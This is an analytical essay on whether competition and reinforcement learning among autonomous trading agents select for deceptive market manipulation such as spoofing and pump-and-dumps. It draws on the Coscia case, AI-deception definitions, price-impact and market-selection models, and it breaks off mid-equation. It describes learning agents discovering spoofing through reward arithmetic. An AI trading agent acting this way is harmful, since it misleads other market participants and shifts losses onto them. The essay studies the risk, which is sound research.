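# Does competition among autonomous trading agents select for deception?

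## What would it mean for competition to select deceptive trading agents?

Market manipulation is trading, or pretending to trade, in a way that gives other people a false picture of supply, demand or price. The law has mostly treated it as something a person decides to do, but a trading program can learn its way of trading by trial and error, or survive in a market because it earned more than its rivals, without anyone having chosen the behaviour that earned the money. Economists and AI researchers have therefore begun to ask whether competition among such programs can produce manipulation that no designer asked for.

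### Seventeen lots of crude oil

In the autumn of 2011 Michael Coscia, a commodities trader, ran an automated program on the exchange ICE Futures Europe. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2013), in which Britain's Financial Conduct Authority fined Coscia for market abuse, sets out one run of the program order by order. The program had just bought 17 lots of crude oil futures at $115.86 a barrel (a lot is 1,000 barrels) and now had to sell them. The highest price anyone was bidding was $115.84, so an immediate sale would have lost money. This is what the program did instead:

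| Milliseconds | Action | Best bid | Best offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Offers 17 lots at 115.88 | 115.84 | 115.86 |
| 22 | Bids for 99 lots at 115.82 | 115.84 | 115.86 |
| 129 | Bids for 88 lots at 115.83 | 115.84 | 115.86 |
| 256 | Bids for 122 lots at 115.86 | 115.85 | 115.88 |
| 285 | Sells the 17 lots at 115.88 | | |
| 299 | Cancels the bid for 122 lots | 115.87 | 115.90 |
| 313 | Cancels the bid for 88 lots | 115.87 | 115.90 |
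| 315 | Cancels the bid for 99 lots | 115.87 | 115.90 |

The three bids totaled 309 lots in a market where the average displayed order was 2, so it looked as though a large buyer had arrived. Other traders placed buy orders, someone bought the program's 17 lots at $115.88, and 30 milliseconds later all the false bids were gone. The program had bought those lots a moment earlier by doing the reverse, using large false offers to push the price down. It made two cents a barrel, or $340 on the 17 lots, in less than a second, and it often repeated the pattern hundreds of times a day.

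All this happened on a limit order book, the public list of unfilled orders to buy and sell an asset. *Latency and liquidity provision in a limit order book* (2015) explains that most exchanges rank these orders by price and then by time of arrival. The spread is the gap between the highest bid and the lowest offer. A market order trades at once, while a limit order waits in the list. Market makers keep both a bid and an offer in the book to earn the spread, but they lose money when the price moves before they can adjust their quotes.

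Traders have good reason to watch the queues. *Queue Imbalance as a One-Tick-Ahead Price Predictor in a Limit Order Book* (2015) reports that when more size waits on one side of the book than on the other, the difference helps to predict the next price move. Displayed orders also have price impact, meaning that they change the asset's price, even when nobody trades against them. *Limit Order Books* (2010), a review of the field, cites measurements in which a limit order moved the market about a quarter as much as a market order of the same size. That is a large effect for an order that its owner can withdraw. A trader who infers value from the orders that others display is a book-reading trader. The FCA thought Coscia's most likely victims were other automated traders, so his case was already one of a program misleading other programs.

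The FCA called the practice "layering". The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission called the same kind of trading by Coscia "spoofing" when it announced its own settlement (CFTC, 2013), and that is the more common term. Spoofing means placing orders with the intent to cancel them before anyone fills them, so that others misread supply or demand. Three related practices also matter here. In a pump-and-dump, a trader buys to push a price up and then sells to those who followed the rise. *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (2025) defines it by the false claims traditionally used to raise the price, but purchases alone can raise it if enough other traders chase trends. Wash trading, as Futures Fundamentals' *Preventing Market Abuse* defines it, means trades that change no ownership and so send false signals about price and volume. Benchmark manipulation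 is an attempt to distort a published reference price, the kind used to settle other contracts, through false inputs to its calculation or through trading.

### Deception with and without intent

Each of Coscia's bids was a real order that a fast enough seller could have traded against, so none was false in the way a lie is. The sequence of his actions misled people. *Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) illustrates this with a short series of purchases, bids, cancellations and sales that looks like spoofing in one sequence and like ordinary trading in another.

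Functional deception fits such cases best. It means sending a signal that leads others to act as if something false were true, and gaining by it, whether or not anyone intends this. For example, a predatory firefly that copies another species' mating flash deceives its prey in this sense, whatever goes on in its head. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) borrowed the concept from work on animal signals so that researchers could identify deception by an AI system without first ascribing intent to it, which is hard to do for present systems and may remain so.

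*AI Deception* (Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a formal definition. A sender sends a signal, and a receiver forms a belief and acts on it. The signal is deceptive if the action benefits or could benefit the sender, the action is a reasonable response to the belief, and the belief doesn't match the sender's own. In the oil example, the signal is the 309 lots, the belief is that a big buyer has arrived, the action is to buy at $115.88, and the benefit is a sale two cents above the purchase price. The last condition is hard to apply to a simple trading program, which may have no real beliefs. For trading, it seems better to compare the receiver's belief with what the program will do. The order book showed demand for 309 lots, but the program would cancel all of it at the first sign of a fill.

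Under American law, spoofing requires an intent to cancel, a guilty state of mind that lawyers call scienter. In *United States v. Michael Coscia*, Ripple (2017), writing for the federal appeals court that upheld Coscia's conviction, distinguished spoofing from lawful cancellation by when the trader decides to cancel. A lawful trader cancels because of something that happens after placing the order, whereas a spoofer already intends to cancel when placing it. Much of the evidence of Coscia's intent came from the design of his software. The program withdrew all the remaining large orders as soon as any part of one traded, but withdrew nothing when part of the small order traded. A person had asked for this behavior, and if the program had instead learned it from its own profits, prosecutors would have had no such request to show a jury. Under CFTC guidance, reckless trading does not count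 as spoofing, so Byrd concludes that a program that learned to spoof by itself might not break the American rule.

European Union law is closer to the functional idea. *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) counts an order as manipulation if it gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price, unless the trader can show that they had a legitimate reason and followed accepted practice.

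One can also define intent by behaviour. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) sets out a test due to Ward and colleagues, under which an agent intends an outcome if that outcome is the reason it chose one policy over another. To apply it, suppose someone guaranteed the program a buyer at $115.88. If every order carries a small fee, the program would then do better without posting its bids for 309 lots, so attracting a buyer was the reason for the bids and the program intended to attract one. A program that learned to spoof could meet this test as easily as one that a person wrote to spoof. But *Ethical Implications* itself applies the idea to the design of an algorithm, and by that standard the same learning program may not count as intentionally deceptive, because its designer may have built it to make money and given no thought to false bids.

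Tacit collusion, in which traders jointly benefit from holding back from competition without any agreement or communication, is a related harm that need not involve deception. Goldstein's *AI Trading in Financial Markets* describes speculators who all receive information about an asset's value. If they compete, they trade heavily on it and reduce one another's profits. If they all trade less aggressively, each keeps more profit, but trading becomes harder for everyone else and prices carry less information. The other traders are harmed, but nobody has shown them a false order. The biologists' definition of deception excludes withholding a signal, and a trader who buys less than it profitably could is withholding one. Collusion starts to become deceptive when the group acts together to move a price. Goldstein also describes programs that jointly push a price beyond what the news justifies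 and profit from traders who follow the trend, which is a coordinated pump-and-dump.

### Four processes that go by the name of selection

Selection here means any process in which more profitable strategies gain capital, copies or continued use while less profitable ones lose them. As in biology, it requires variation, a way to retain what worked, and differences in how widely the variants spread. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) argues that AI systems easily meet the last requirement because people copy and imitate some systems more than others. In trading, at least four different processes fit this definition, and a claim that is true of one may be false of the others.

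The fastest form of selection is an agent's own learning from reward. The agent varies its actions, bidding on one occasion and waiting on another, and the program retains a set of numbers that makes profitable actions more likely next time. An agent can go through years of simulated trading in hours. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) compares this kind of training to the development of a single organism, and compares the choices of developers, customers and regulators to the forces that decide which organisms survive.

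Capital can also move towards profitable agents while every agent keeps the same strategy. The variation is then between agents, and successful strategies are retained by gaining more capital. This is slow when the capital comes only from reinvested profit. Suppose an agent that starts with 1 per cent of the market's capital earns 20 per cent a year while everyone else earns 5 per cent. It needs about 34 years to hold half the total. Outside investors can make this much faster by moving their money after a good quarter. But doubling a spoofer's capital may add little to its profit, which depends on how many other traders read the order book and how strongly they react.

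Trading firms run a selection process when they build several versions of a program, test them and keep the one that performs best. The versions differ in code, settings or training data, the firm keeps the winner's code unchanged, and a round takes between a night and several months. Whether this process selects for deception depends partly on the test. The cheapest test replays historical prices, which do not react to the program's orders. A false bid in such a replay attracts no buyers, so a spoofing version would incur fees without any gain, and the firm would drop it. Byrd used a simulated market for this reason, so that the other traders could respond. Firms that select on live profits, or in a simulator with reactive traders, could keep a manipulative version without anyone checking how it made money.

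Strategies also vary across firms and vendors, and one persists when customers buy it or rivals imitate it. A customer can switch to last year's best-performing product in a day, but a rival may need months to reproduce it and will often get it wrong. Byrd notes that public market data do not reveal which orders came from the same trader. An outsider can see that a competitor makes money without being able to identify the false bids behind it. Manipulation should therefore spread more easily through software sales, or through staff who change jobs, than through observation.

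*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) gives a simple argument that selection could favour deception in particular. In one of its models, an AI's reproductive success is the sum of a contribution from real capability and a contribution from deception. If any combination of the two is possible, selection drives both towards their maximum, because a system that is both skilled and deceptive reproduces more than one that is equally skilled but honest. The paper focuses on AIs that deceive human evaluators, and suggests that replacing the evaluators' judgement with objective criteria could remove the pressure to deceive them. That remedy does not help in trading, where profit is already an objective criterion and the deceived parties are other traders.

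When applied to markets, the model's weak point is that it adds the reward for deceiving as if it were independent of what everyone else does. *Multi-Agent Risks* discusses frequency-dependent selection, in which the success of a behaviour depends on how common it already is, and spoofing looks like a clear example. A lone spoofer among honest traders exploits an order book that is informative. As false orders multiply, the book becomes less predictive and traders have less reason to react to it.

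### How the experiments work

Most of the evidence on learning agents comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and shifts towards the actions that earned more. Q-learning is a simple form of it. The program keeps a table with an entry for every pair of situation and action, and each entry is a running estimate of the reward that will follow, counting later steps as well as the present one. After each action it revises one entry:

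new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (reward + γ × best estimate in the next situation)

Here α, between 0 and 1, sets the weight on new experience, and γ discounts later rewards. With α = 0.1 and γ = 1, an agent might pay 1 in fees to post a large bid that then lets it sell at a gain of 20. Its estimate of the value of posting the bid starts at 0, rises to 0.1 × (−1 + 20) = 1.9 after one trial and 3.61 after two, and approaches 19 with repetition. The bid itself earns nothing, but it acquires value because profitable sales follow it. Functional deception can arise from this arithmetic alone, without any entry in the table referring to what other traders believe.

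The agent has to try the bid first. Q-learning programs therefore explore by sometimes choosing an action other than the one that currently looks best. Goldstein notes that they generally explore less as their estimates become more reliable. Whether an agent ever finds a manipulative strategy can depend on settings such as the exploration rate, and on whether its designer gave it the necessary actions. For example, an agent that can place only market orders cannot spoof.

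The market around the learner is usually an agent-based simulation, in which many trading programs interact and their orders determine prices. Byrd's has 500 traders that bid more or less at random around a private valuation, 500 that trade whenever the price departs from their own estimate of value, and 10 fast traders that read the order book. Simulation is attractive because the experimenter can see who placed every order and can run the market again with the manipulation switched off. For comparison, Byrd simulated 200 trading days with an honest version of a hand-written spoofer. Goldstein adds that theory cannot yet predict how large learning algorithms will interact, and that real market data do not show who is using which algorithm.

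Goldstein also thinks that differences between behaviour inside and outside the laboratory are less of a worry with algorithms than with people, because an algorithm has no information about which setting it is in. This is true of the learning algorithm, but the researcher invents the traders around it, and they may not behave like real ones. *Neural Stochastic Agent-Based Limit Order Book Simulation* (2023) calls the usual agent types simplifications of real market participants, and describes an earlier simulation in which spoofing more easily misled traders that read the order book. If such traders never learn to distrust large orders, spoofing will remain profitable for as long as the simulation runs.

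### Two questions

Whether a profit-seeking agent can discover manipulation is a separate question from whether competition among many agents spreads it. One learner in a market of fixed traders is enough to show that discovery is possible. Testing for spread requires a population in which strategies can spread or decline and the victims can also change their behaviour. *Multi-Agent Risks* draws a related distinction between competitive pressure and selection pressure. Programs that never change can compete fiercely, but no strategy spreads among them unless successful programs gain money, are copied or stay in use. Even if an agent can discover manipulation, it may not spread, because a strategy that is profitable for one agent may stop being profitable when a hundred use it. Manipulation that no program would discover unaided can still spread once somebody has written it.

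## When does misleading a market pay?

Selection can favour manipulation only where manipulation makes money, and a trader who buys shares to push the price up and then sells the same amount should, on average, lose. The trader pays more with each purchase as the price rises, then receives less with each sale as the selling pushes it back down. *Stock Market Manipulations* (Aggarwal and Wu, 2006) calls this the unraveling problem.

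### The round trip

Huberman and Stanzl (2004), in *Price Manipulation and Quasi-Arbitrage*, worked out when this reasoning holds. Their trader knows nothing about the asset's value but has studied how its price responds to orders. A round trip is a sequence of trades that starts and ends with no holding. It is a manipulation if its expected profit is positive, because a trader who doesn't know the asset's value can only be profiting from their own effect on the price.

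Whether such a trade exists depends on how price impact grows with order size. Impact is linear if an order for nine lots moves the price nine times as far as an order for one lot, and concave if it moves the price less than nine times as far. Under square-root impact, for example, it moves the price three times as far.

Suppose that a single lot moves the price by 1, and that each trade fills at the average of the prices before and after it. Prices here are measured from their starting level. The trader buys nine lots one at a time, paying 0.5 for the first, 1.5 for the second and so on up to 8.5 for the last, then sells all nine in one order.

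| | Linear impact | Square-root impact |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the nine purchases | 40.5 | 40.5 |
| Price after the purchases | 9 | 9 |
| Price after the sale | 0 | 6 |
| Average price received | 4.5 | 7.5 |
| Proceeds of the sale | 40.5 | 67.5 |
| Profit | 0 | 27 |

Under linear impact, the price depends only on how many lots the trader holds, so selling them all reverses the rise exactly, however the trader divides the orders. Under square-root impact, nine purchases of one lot each raise the price more than one sale of nine lots lowers it. The trader buys the nine lots for 40.5 and sells them for 67.5, making a profit of 27 at the expense of the people on the other side of the trades. They could avoid this loss by lowering the price as much for one sale of nine lots as for nine sales of one lot.

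If large orders moved the price more than in proportion to their size, the trader could instead buy in blocks and sell in single lots. Huberman and Stanzl use this pair of strategies to prove that only linear impact rules out manipulation. Their result concerns permanent impact, the part that stays in the price for later trades, and assumes that the relation between trade size and impact doesn't change over time. Temporary impact, which affects only the trade that causes it, doesn't have to be linear. They also show that when permanent impact is not linear, the expected profit can grow without limit, and faster than the risk. In the example, a trader who bought and sold 100 lots instead of nine would make 4,500 instead of 27.

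### Is impact concave in real markets?

Measured price impact is concave, meaning that it grows more slowly as orders get larger. *Agent-based models for latent liquidity and concave price impact* (2013) notes that researchers since 1997 have found impact to be roughly proportional to the square root of order size, and adds the average impact of about 30,000 large orders that the investment firm CFM executed in sterling futures.

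Real markets may not offer the profit in the table. Traders usually split a large order into many small pieces, and the square-root law describes the impact of all the pieces together. If it applies to the nine purchases as a group, they raise the price to 3 instead of 9. The trader then pays about 17.8 for the nine lots, sells them for 13.5 and loses 4.3. *A fully consistent, minimal model for non-linear market impact* (2014) describes a market in which impact is concave and no round trip makes money. In that model, a trader who switches from heavy buying to selling moves the price considerably more than simpler models predict. In *Diffusive in plain sight*, Bonart (2026) derives the square-root law for trading that carries no information, and concludes that impact must adapt to each participant's pattern of orders. If so, a trader could not keep profiting from the same pattern.

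However, there is no general proof that concave impact is harmless. In many models, the effect of a trade fades with time. *Optimal execution with nonlinear transient market impact* (2014) points out that such a model can pass the known tests for ruling out manipulation and still allow it.

The trader needs a market that prices each order as if it were unrelated to earlier ones. Simulated markets often work this way. Trained agents found profitable ways to move the price in two such simulations, described in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) and *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets* (Zhou, Chen and Wei, 2026).

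### Costs and noise

The trader in the example makes 27 by trading 18 lots, nine in each direction, so a cost of 1.5 per lot would wipe out the profit. The spread alone can make manipulation unprofitable. Schneider and Lillo (2016), in *Cross-impact and no-dynamic-arbitrage*, studied government bonds on the Italian exchange platform MOT, where trading in one bond also moves the prices of others. Manipulation can be ruled out only if buying the first of two bonds moves the second as much as buying the same amount of the second moves the first. Some pairs of bonds clearly violated this condition, but a simple strategy to exploit the difference would have cost more in spreads than it earned.

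Costs that rise steeply with order size do most damage to the large sale. Suppose each order in the example incurs an extra cost of 0.3 times the square of its size. The nine purchases then cost an extra 2.7 and the sale an extra 24.3, which together come to exactly 27. The trader could still make something by trading less. Tsaknaki and colleagues analyse a trader who buys at one steady rate and then sells at another, and whose expected profit is

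A × v^(1+δ) − B × v²

Here v is the amount bought in each period, δ is the exponent of the impact curve (0.5 for a square root), A measures the gain from moving the price, and B measures trading costs. A is positive if the trader buys slowly enough and sells fast enough. When A is positive, the gain exceeds the cost for small trades but falls below it for large ones, because 1+δ is less than 2. Costs therefore cap the profit, which would otherwise grow without limit. Under square-root impact, doubling the costs cuts the best trade size to a quarter and the profit to an eighth.

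Volatility leaves the expected profit unchanged but makes it harder to detect. Tsaknaki and colleagues ran 1,000 simulated round trips with a strategy that used the true impact curve. At low volatility, the average profit was 0.0013 with a standard deviation of 0.0171, and they could distinguish the average from zero. At a volatility about eight times higher, which they estimated from Microsoft's share price, the standard deviation was 0.1442, and they could no longer distinguish the average from zero. If the true average is 0.0013, it would take about 700 round trips at the low volatility for the average profit to be two standard errors above zero, and about 49,000 at the high one. If a firm compared two programs over a few hundred round trips, the difference in their profits would mostly reflect luck, so selection would only weakly favor the program with the higher expected profit.

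### When other traders respond

Linear impact rules out a profit only under three conditions, each of which can fail: buying moves the price as much as selling does, the market does not become easier to trade in, and nobody else reacts to the trades.

*Stock Price Manipulation, Market Microstructure and Asymmetric Information* (Allen and Gorton, 1991) gives a reason why purchases might move prices more than sales. People who need cash often have to sell immediately, whereas buyers can usually choose when to trade and tend to buy at the same times. A purchase at any other time is more likely than a sale to come from someone with information, so market makers respond to it more strongly. If each purchase in the example raised the price by 1 and each sale lowered it by 0.5, buying nine lots and then selling them would earn 20.25. The market makers would lose that amount, but they could protect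 themselves by allowing for the chance that a buyer is a manipulator.

A market can also become easier to trade in after a trader buys and before they sell. In an example from Huberman and Stanzl, the price starts at 10 and rises by 1 for each unit bought in the first two periods, but does not react to trades in the third. A trader who buys five units in each of the first two periods pays 175, then sells all ten at 20 for a profit of 25. The losers are the traders who will buy any quantity at 20 without lowering their price.

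In August 2004, Citigroup profited from this kind of slow price adjustment. The bond-trading system MTS required market makers to keep their bid and offer prices close together. As Aggarwal and Wu recount, Citigroup placed orders to sell €11 billion of European government bonds within two minutes, later bought back €4 billion and made €15 million. Many dealers then refused to trade to protect themselves.

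Traders who follow trends can make manipulation profitable even if market makers price every order correctly. Suppose impact is linear again and, after the trader buys nine lots, trend followers see the rise and buy three, taking the price from 9 to 12. The trader then sells nine lots as the price falls from 12 to 3, receives 67.5 and again makes 27. The followers paid 31.5 for their three lots and can sell them for only 4.5, so they lose the same 27. They could avoid this loss by not buying on a price rise alone, but then they would also miss the rises that reflect real news.

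*Behavior Based Manipulation* finds that a manipulator can profit from a pump-and-dump when some investors are reluctant to sell at a loss and other traders have limited ability to bet against the inflated price. How long any such group of investors can keep losing depends on whether they learn or run out of money, and whether new investors replace them.

### When a manipulator looks informed

Allen and Gale (1992) showed that a speculator with no information can profit even from fully rational investors, provided those investors think the speculator might be informed.

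Suppose a share is worth 20 if a takeover is coming and 10 if not. A large buyer appears and then resells before any announcement. If three out of four such buyers know of a takeover, investors can reasonably pay 17.5 for the shares. A manipulator who bought at 12 makes 5.5 on each, although no takeover is coming. Investors lose 7.5 on each share they buy from a manipulator but gain 2.5 on each one from an informed trader, so on average they break even. Much of the manipulator's profit comes indirectly from informed traders, who could have sold for 20 if nobody had imitated them. Knowing who the buyer was would help investors more than refusing to buy until the announcement, because refusing would also make them miss the good purchases.

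Aggarwal and Wu added traders who look for signs of information in prices, volumes and rumours. In the model, these traders compete with one another for shares, which raises the manipulator's profit, so having more of them can make the market less efficient.

Aggarwal and Wu also collected 142 manipulation cases brought by the US Securities and Exchange Commission between 1990 and 2001. Where manipulators bought first and sold later, prices were higher when they sold than when they bought, so the unraveling problem had not stopped them. But most of these cases involved rumours, wash trades or similar tactics as well as ordinary purchases, and the sample contains only people who were caught. The cases are good evidence that pump-and-dumps can pay, but much weaker evidence that buying and selling alone can.

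Informed traders can mislead the market too. *Informed Manipulation* (Chakraborty and Yilmaz, 2004) models informed traders who first trade against their own information at a loss, then recover the loss later if enough rounds of trading remain. But in Peck's model, where informed traders want to push expectations in opposite directions, there is an equilibrium in which the first round of prices reveals the truth and the manipulation fails.

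### Contracts tied to a price

A trader can lose money on every purchase and still profit overall by holding a contract whose payout depends on the price. *A Framework for the Analysis of Market Manipulation* (2021) describes traders who accept losses on trades that feed into a published price index because they hold larger positions tied to that index. Even a firm with a small share of the market can do this if it times its trades well.

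Suppose the trader in the linear example also has a contract that pays the benchmark price on 100 lots. Buying nine lots just before the benchmark is calculated costs 40.5 and raises the payout by 900. Even if the price then immediately returns to 0 and the nine lots sell for nothing, the trader gains 859.5. The other party to the contract bears the loss, and could insist on a benchmark that averages ten prices from different times of day. If the trader's purchases affected only one of those prices, the extra payout would fall to 90, still more than the 40.5 cost. The manipulation would lose money only if the contract covered fewer than 45 lots, so the size of the contract matters as well as the design of the benchmark.

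How a firm keeps its accounts would affect which trading programs it keeps. The firm would drop the program that made the losing purchases if it judged each program by its own profits, but would keep that program if it judged each one by its effect on the firm's total profit.

### Orders that never trade

Spoofing avoids most of the cost of moving a price, because the spoofer doesn't intend the orders that move it to trade. It works only if other traders keep reacting to orders they know may be false. In *Spoofing in Equilibrium*, Williams and Skrzypacz (2021) asked whether they would.

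In their model an asset is worth either 1 or −1, and a market maker sets prices so as to break even on average. Some traders know the value, while others buy or sell for unrelated reasons. Honest traders sometimes have to cancel an order. A trader who simply buys pays a price equal to the share of traders who are informed, for example 0.5 if half of them are. A spoofer who wants to buy first places a sell order and cancels it. The market maker now sees a cancelled sale followed by a purchase, which could have come from one spoofer or from two honest traders. If it came from two honest traders, their orders point in opposite directions and reveal nothing on balance, so the asset's expected value is 0. The spoofer therefore pays

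share of informed traders × probability that the sequence came from a spoofer

This is always less than the price of buying directly, as long as honest traders sometimes cancel. If they never did, the market maker would ignore cancelled orders and spoofing would earn nothing. Williams and Skrzypacz note that high-frequency traders, who cancel often, can therefore make spoofing more attractive to others without spoofing themselves.

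Spoofers reduce one another's profits, as frequency-dependent selection would suggest, but in this model they do not eliminate those profits. Suppose half of all traders are informed, a fifth can spoof, and honest traders cancel half of their orders. If 5 per cent of all traders spoof, a spoofer pays 0.125 instead of 0.5. If everyone who can spoof does so, the price rises to about 0.29, still below 0.5.

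Penalties can limit the number of spoofers. With an expected penalty of 0.3 and the other assumptions unchanged, the model's formula implies that about 3 per cent of traders spoof when 35 per cent are informed, 14 per cent when 70 per cent are, and 4 per cent when 95 per cent are. When few traders are informed, orders barely move the price. When nearly all are informed, honest traders rarely trade in opposite directions, so a cancelled sale followed by a purchase looks suspicious. Williams and Skrzypacz therefore expect the most spoofing in markets that are neither very easy nor very hard to trade in.

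The market maker breaks even by widening its spread, so other traders bear the cost of spoofing. In one of Williams and Skrzypacz's numerical examples, spoofing widens the average spread from 1.08 to 1.19. Ignoring all cancelled orders would make the market maker misprice the asset in a different way, because some of those orders carry real information. Williams and Skrzypacz therefore doubt that warning traders about spoofing is enough to end it.

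Their model leaves out the risk that someone fills the false order. In *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks*, Fabre and Challet (2025) point out that spoofers usually limit this risk by placing orders some distance from the best price. Coscia's first two false bids, for example, were one and two cents below the best bid. Fabre and Challet trained a neural network on orders from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase to predict how a new order's size and distance from the best price would affect the price. They then used the network to estimate what a spoofer could expect to gain, and found that 31 per cent of large orders could have spoofed the market. These orders were not necessarily spoofs, since the traders who placed them may have wanted them filled.

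## Which traders survive when capital follows profit?

In 1950 the economist Armen Alchian argued that the firms that survive competition are those that make a profit, whether through skill or luck. Milton Friedman went further in 1953, arguing that firms that happen to behave as if they were maximising profit will prosper and expand while others lose resources, so economists can reasonably assume that firms maximise profit. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) describes similar arguments about investors that Eugene Fama and Paul Cootner made in the 1960s. Cootner argued that traders who forecast better than average would grow richer, so their forecasts would carry more weight in the price and bring it closer to the asset's true value.

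By Alchian's standard, a trader who profits by misleading others is as fit as one who profits by forecasting well. Cootner's conclusion holds only if traders get rich by forecasting well.

### Betting on beliefs

A small example in Blume and Easley (2008), *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, shows how wealth moves towards good forecasters. In each round either event A or event B happens. One asset pays out only if A happens, the other only if B does. All traders save the same fraction of their wealth, and each divides these savings between the two assets according to the probabilities they believe in. The price of the A asset is then the average of everyone's probability for A, weighted by wealth. When A happens,

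new wealth share = old wealth share × (trader's probability for A ÷ price of the A asset)

and the same formula holds for B.

Suppose the true probability of A is 0.6. One trader knows this, another thinks it is 0.5, and each starts with half the wealth, so the A asset costs 0.55. If A happens, the accurate trader's share rises to 54.5 per cent, and if B happens it falls to 44.4 per cent. After 100 rounds in which A happens 60 times, the accurate trader has 88 per cent of the wealth. Even after 100 rounds, though, there is still about an 18 per cent chance that the mistaken trader is ahead because A has happened less often than expected.

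The formula is a version of the replicator equation, in which a strategy's share of a population grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average. Here the share is of the traders' total wealth. Blume and Easley point out that the formula is also Bayes' rule with wealth shares in place of probabilities, so the price changes just as a statistician's forecast would if the statistician started out undecided between the traders' views.

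Alvaro Sandroni (in 2000) and Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, proved more general results. They assume complete markets, in which traders can bet on every possible event. Blume and Easley also assume a limit on how much everyone can consume in total. When beliefs are fixed, each trader has a survival index:

log of the discount factor − distance between the trader's beliefs and the truth

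The discount factor is the weight a trader gives to consumption one round later, so more patient traders have higher discount factors. The distance is zero for accurate beliefs. A trader whose index is lower than someone else's eventually loses everything, regardless of attitudes to risk. But patience can make up for bad forecasts. In the example, the mistaken trader's beliefs are at a distance of about 0.02 from the truth. If that trader had a discount factor of 0.97 and the accurate trader had one of 0.95, the mistaken trader would end up with all the wealth.

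Outside these assumptions, accurate traders can lose to mistaken ones of equal patience. Blume and Easley describe a market whose only asset doubles the money invested in it. One trader knows this, and another believes that it triples the money. The optimist therefore saves more each round, and the accurate trader has no way to bet against the optimist's belief. They start with equal wealth, but after ten rounds the accurate trader has less than 2 per cent of their combined wealth. Blume and Easley (2010), in *Heterogeneity, Selection, and Wealth Dynamics*, add that selection for accurate beliefs can fail when total consumption grows too quickly. *Selection in asset markets* describes cases in which the market never settles, or in which prices come to reflect the worst information available. Massari (2013), in *Comment on If You're so Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?*, shows an error in the 2006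 paper by giving a counterexample to one of its theorems about which traders disappear, though the case of fixed beliefs has a separate proof.

None of these results is evidence about manipulation, because the traders in the models choose what to buy as if their own orders had no effect on the price, so none of them would buy to push it up. Their beliefs about A and B also don't depend on what other people are buying, so a false order would mislead nobody. Traders who read the order book do learn from other people's orders, but in 2008 Blume and Easley thought there was little to say about selection among traders with different private information. The best result they could report was an elaborate example by Mailath and Sandroni, in which better-informed traders sometimes drove out worse-informed ones.

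### Lucky traders and fixed rules

De Long, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann argued in two papers, published in 1990 and 1991, that noise traders could survive even though they act on signals that carry no real information. Noise traders may take more risk than accurate traders and so earn a higher average return, and some of them may be lucky enough to keep the group rich.

Blume and Easley reject this argument because wealth compounds. Suppose each round multiplies a trader's wealth by either 1.6 or 0.5, with equal chances. The average gain is 5 per cent a round, so after 100 rounds average wealth is about 130 times its starting level. But a good round and a bad one together leave a trader with 80 per cent of the original sum, and 50 of each leave about one seventy-thousandth. The high average comes from a few extraordinarily lucky traders, and in any finite group even they eventually lose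 almost everything. The 1991 paper's model avoids this conclusion because it has an unlimited number of traders. It also sets prices from outside the model, so traders' orders can't move them and manipulation is impossible.

Igor Evstigneev, Thorsten Hens and Klaus Schenk-Hoppé, sometimes with Rabah Amir, studied investors who follow fixed rules for dividing their money among assets. The most successful rule divides it in proportion to each asset's expected share of all payouts. If one company is expected to pay 60 per cent of all dividends, the investor puts 60 per cent of the money into it. An investor who does this drives out the others, provided that none of them ends up holding the market as a whole. *SRB Measures For Certain Markov Processes* (2009) notes that such an investor must know all the probabilities. *Survival investment strategies in a continuous-time market model with competition*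 (2018) points out that the investor doesn't need to know what rivals are doing, because the rule depends only on dividends.

A rich investor's purchases raise prices in this model. But the rival rules don't directly use prices, so a price rise doesn't attract buyers a manipulator could sell to.

### Markets as ecologies

Doyne Farmer's models do include traders who react to one another. Farmer, in *Market force, ecology, and evolution*, treats trading strategies as species and the capital behind them as populations. A market maker changes the logarithm of the price in proportion to the net order, so, as with linear impact, a manipulator can't profit from the market maker alone. The average profit that one strategy makes from another is proportional to

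(correlation between its position and the other's next position) − (correlation between their positions at the same time)

A strategy therefore gains by taking positions before others do, and loses by taking them when everyone else does. Under the formula, a trader earns the same profit whether they predicted the others' purchases or caused them. Farmer notes that traders always gain if they take a position, announce it and persuade others to follow.

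When traders reinvest their profits, the capital in each strategy follows the equations that biologists use for predators and prey. These equations can produce stable levels, repeating cycles or chaos. Each strategy is most profitable at a certain size, because its own trades push prices against it. A trader who understands this stops adding capital at that size, while one who keeps reinvesting will eventually drive the profit to zero.

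Scholl, Calinescu and Farmer (2020), in *How Market Ecology Explains Market Malfunction*, simulated a market with three strategies. Value investors buy when the price is below their estimate of the asset's value, trend followers buy after a rise, and noise traders act mostly at random. The price balances supply and demand each day, and each strategy's wealth then changes:

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + f × return)

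Here f is 1 if the strategy simply reinvests its profits, and more than 1 if success also attracts outside money.

Returns depended strongly on how much money already followed each strategy. All three strategies earned about 2 per cent a year when noise traders had 43 per cent of the wealth, value investors 34 per cent and trend followers 23 per cent. Near this point, each strategy's returns fell as its share of wealth grew, and trend followers' returns fell the most. When value investors held 55 per cent, trend followers profited at their expense. After 200 simulated years, wealth shares were often more than 20 per cent away from the point where returns were equal. The largest bursts of volatility came when value investors had just lost a lot of money and trend followers were rich.

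A pump-and-dump might well have been profitable in this market, since trend followers would have bought as the price rose. But none of the three strategies tries one, and reinvestment can only add capital to strategies already in the market.

### Manipulators and book readers

A model of whether manipulation spreads needs both traders who might manipulate and traders who might stop falling for it. Consider two populations. In one, a share x of traders manipulate and the rest trade honestly. In the other, a share y read the order book and the rest ignore it. Suppose that

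manipulator's advantage over an honest trader = 4y − k

book reader's advantage over a trader who ignores the book = 1 − 10x

where k is the expected penalty for manipulation. The numbers are invented. They make manipulation worth 4, before penalties, if everyone reads the book and nothing if nobody does. Reading the book is worth 1 if all orders are honest, and costs money once more than a tenth of potential manipulators are active. The replicator equations are

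rate of change of x = x(1 − x)(4y − k)

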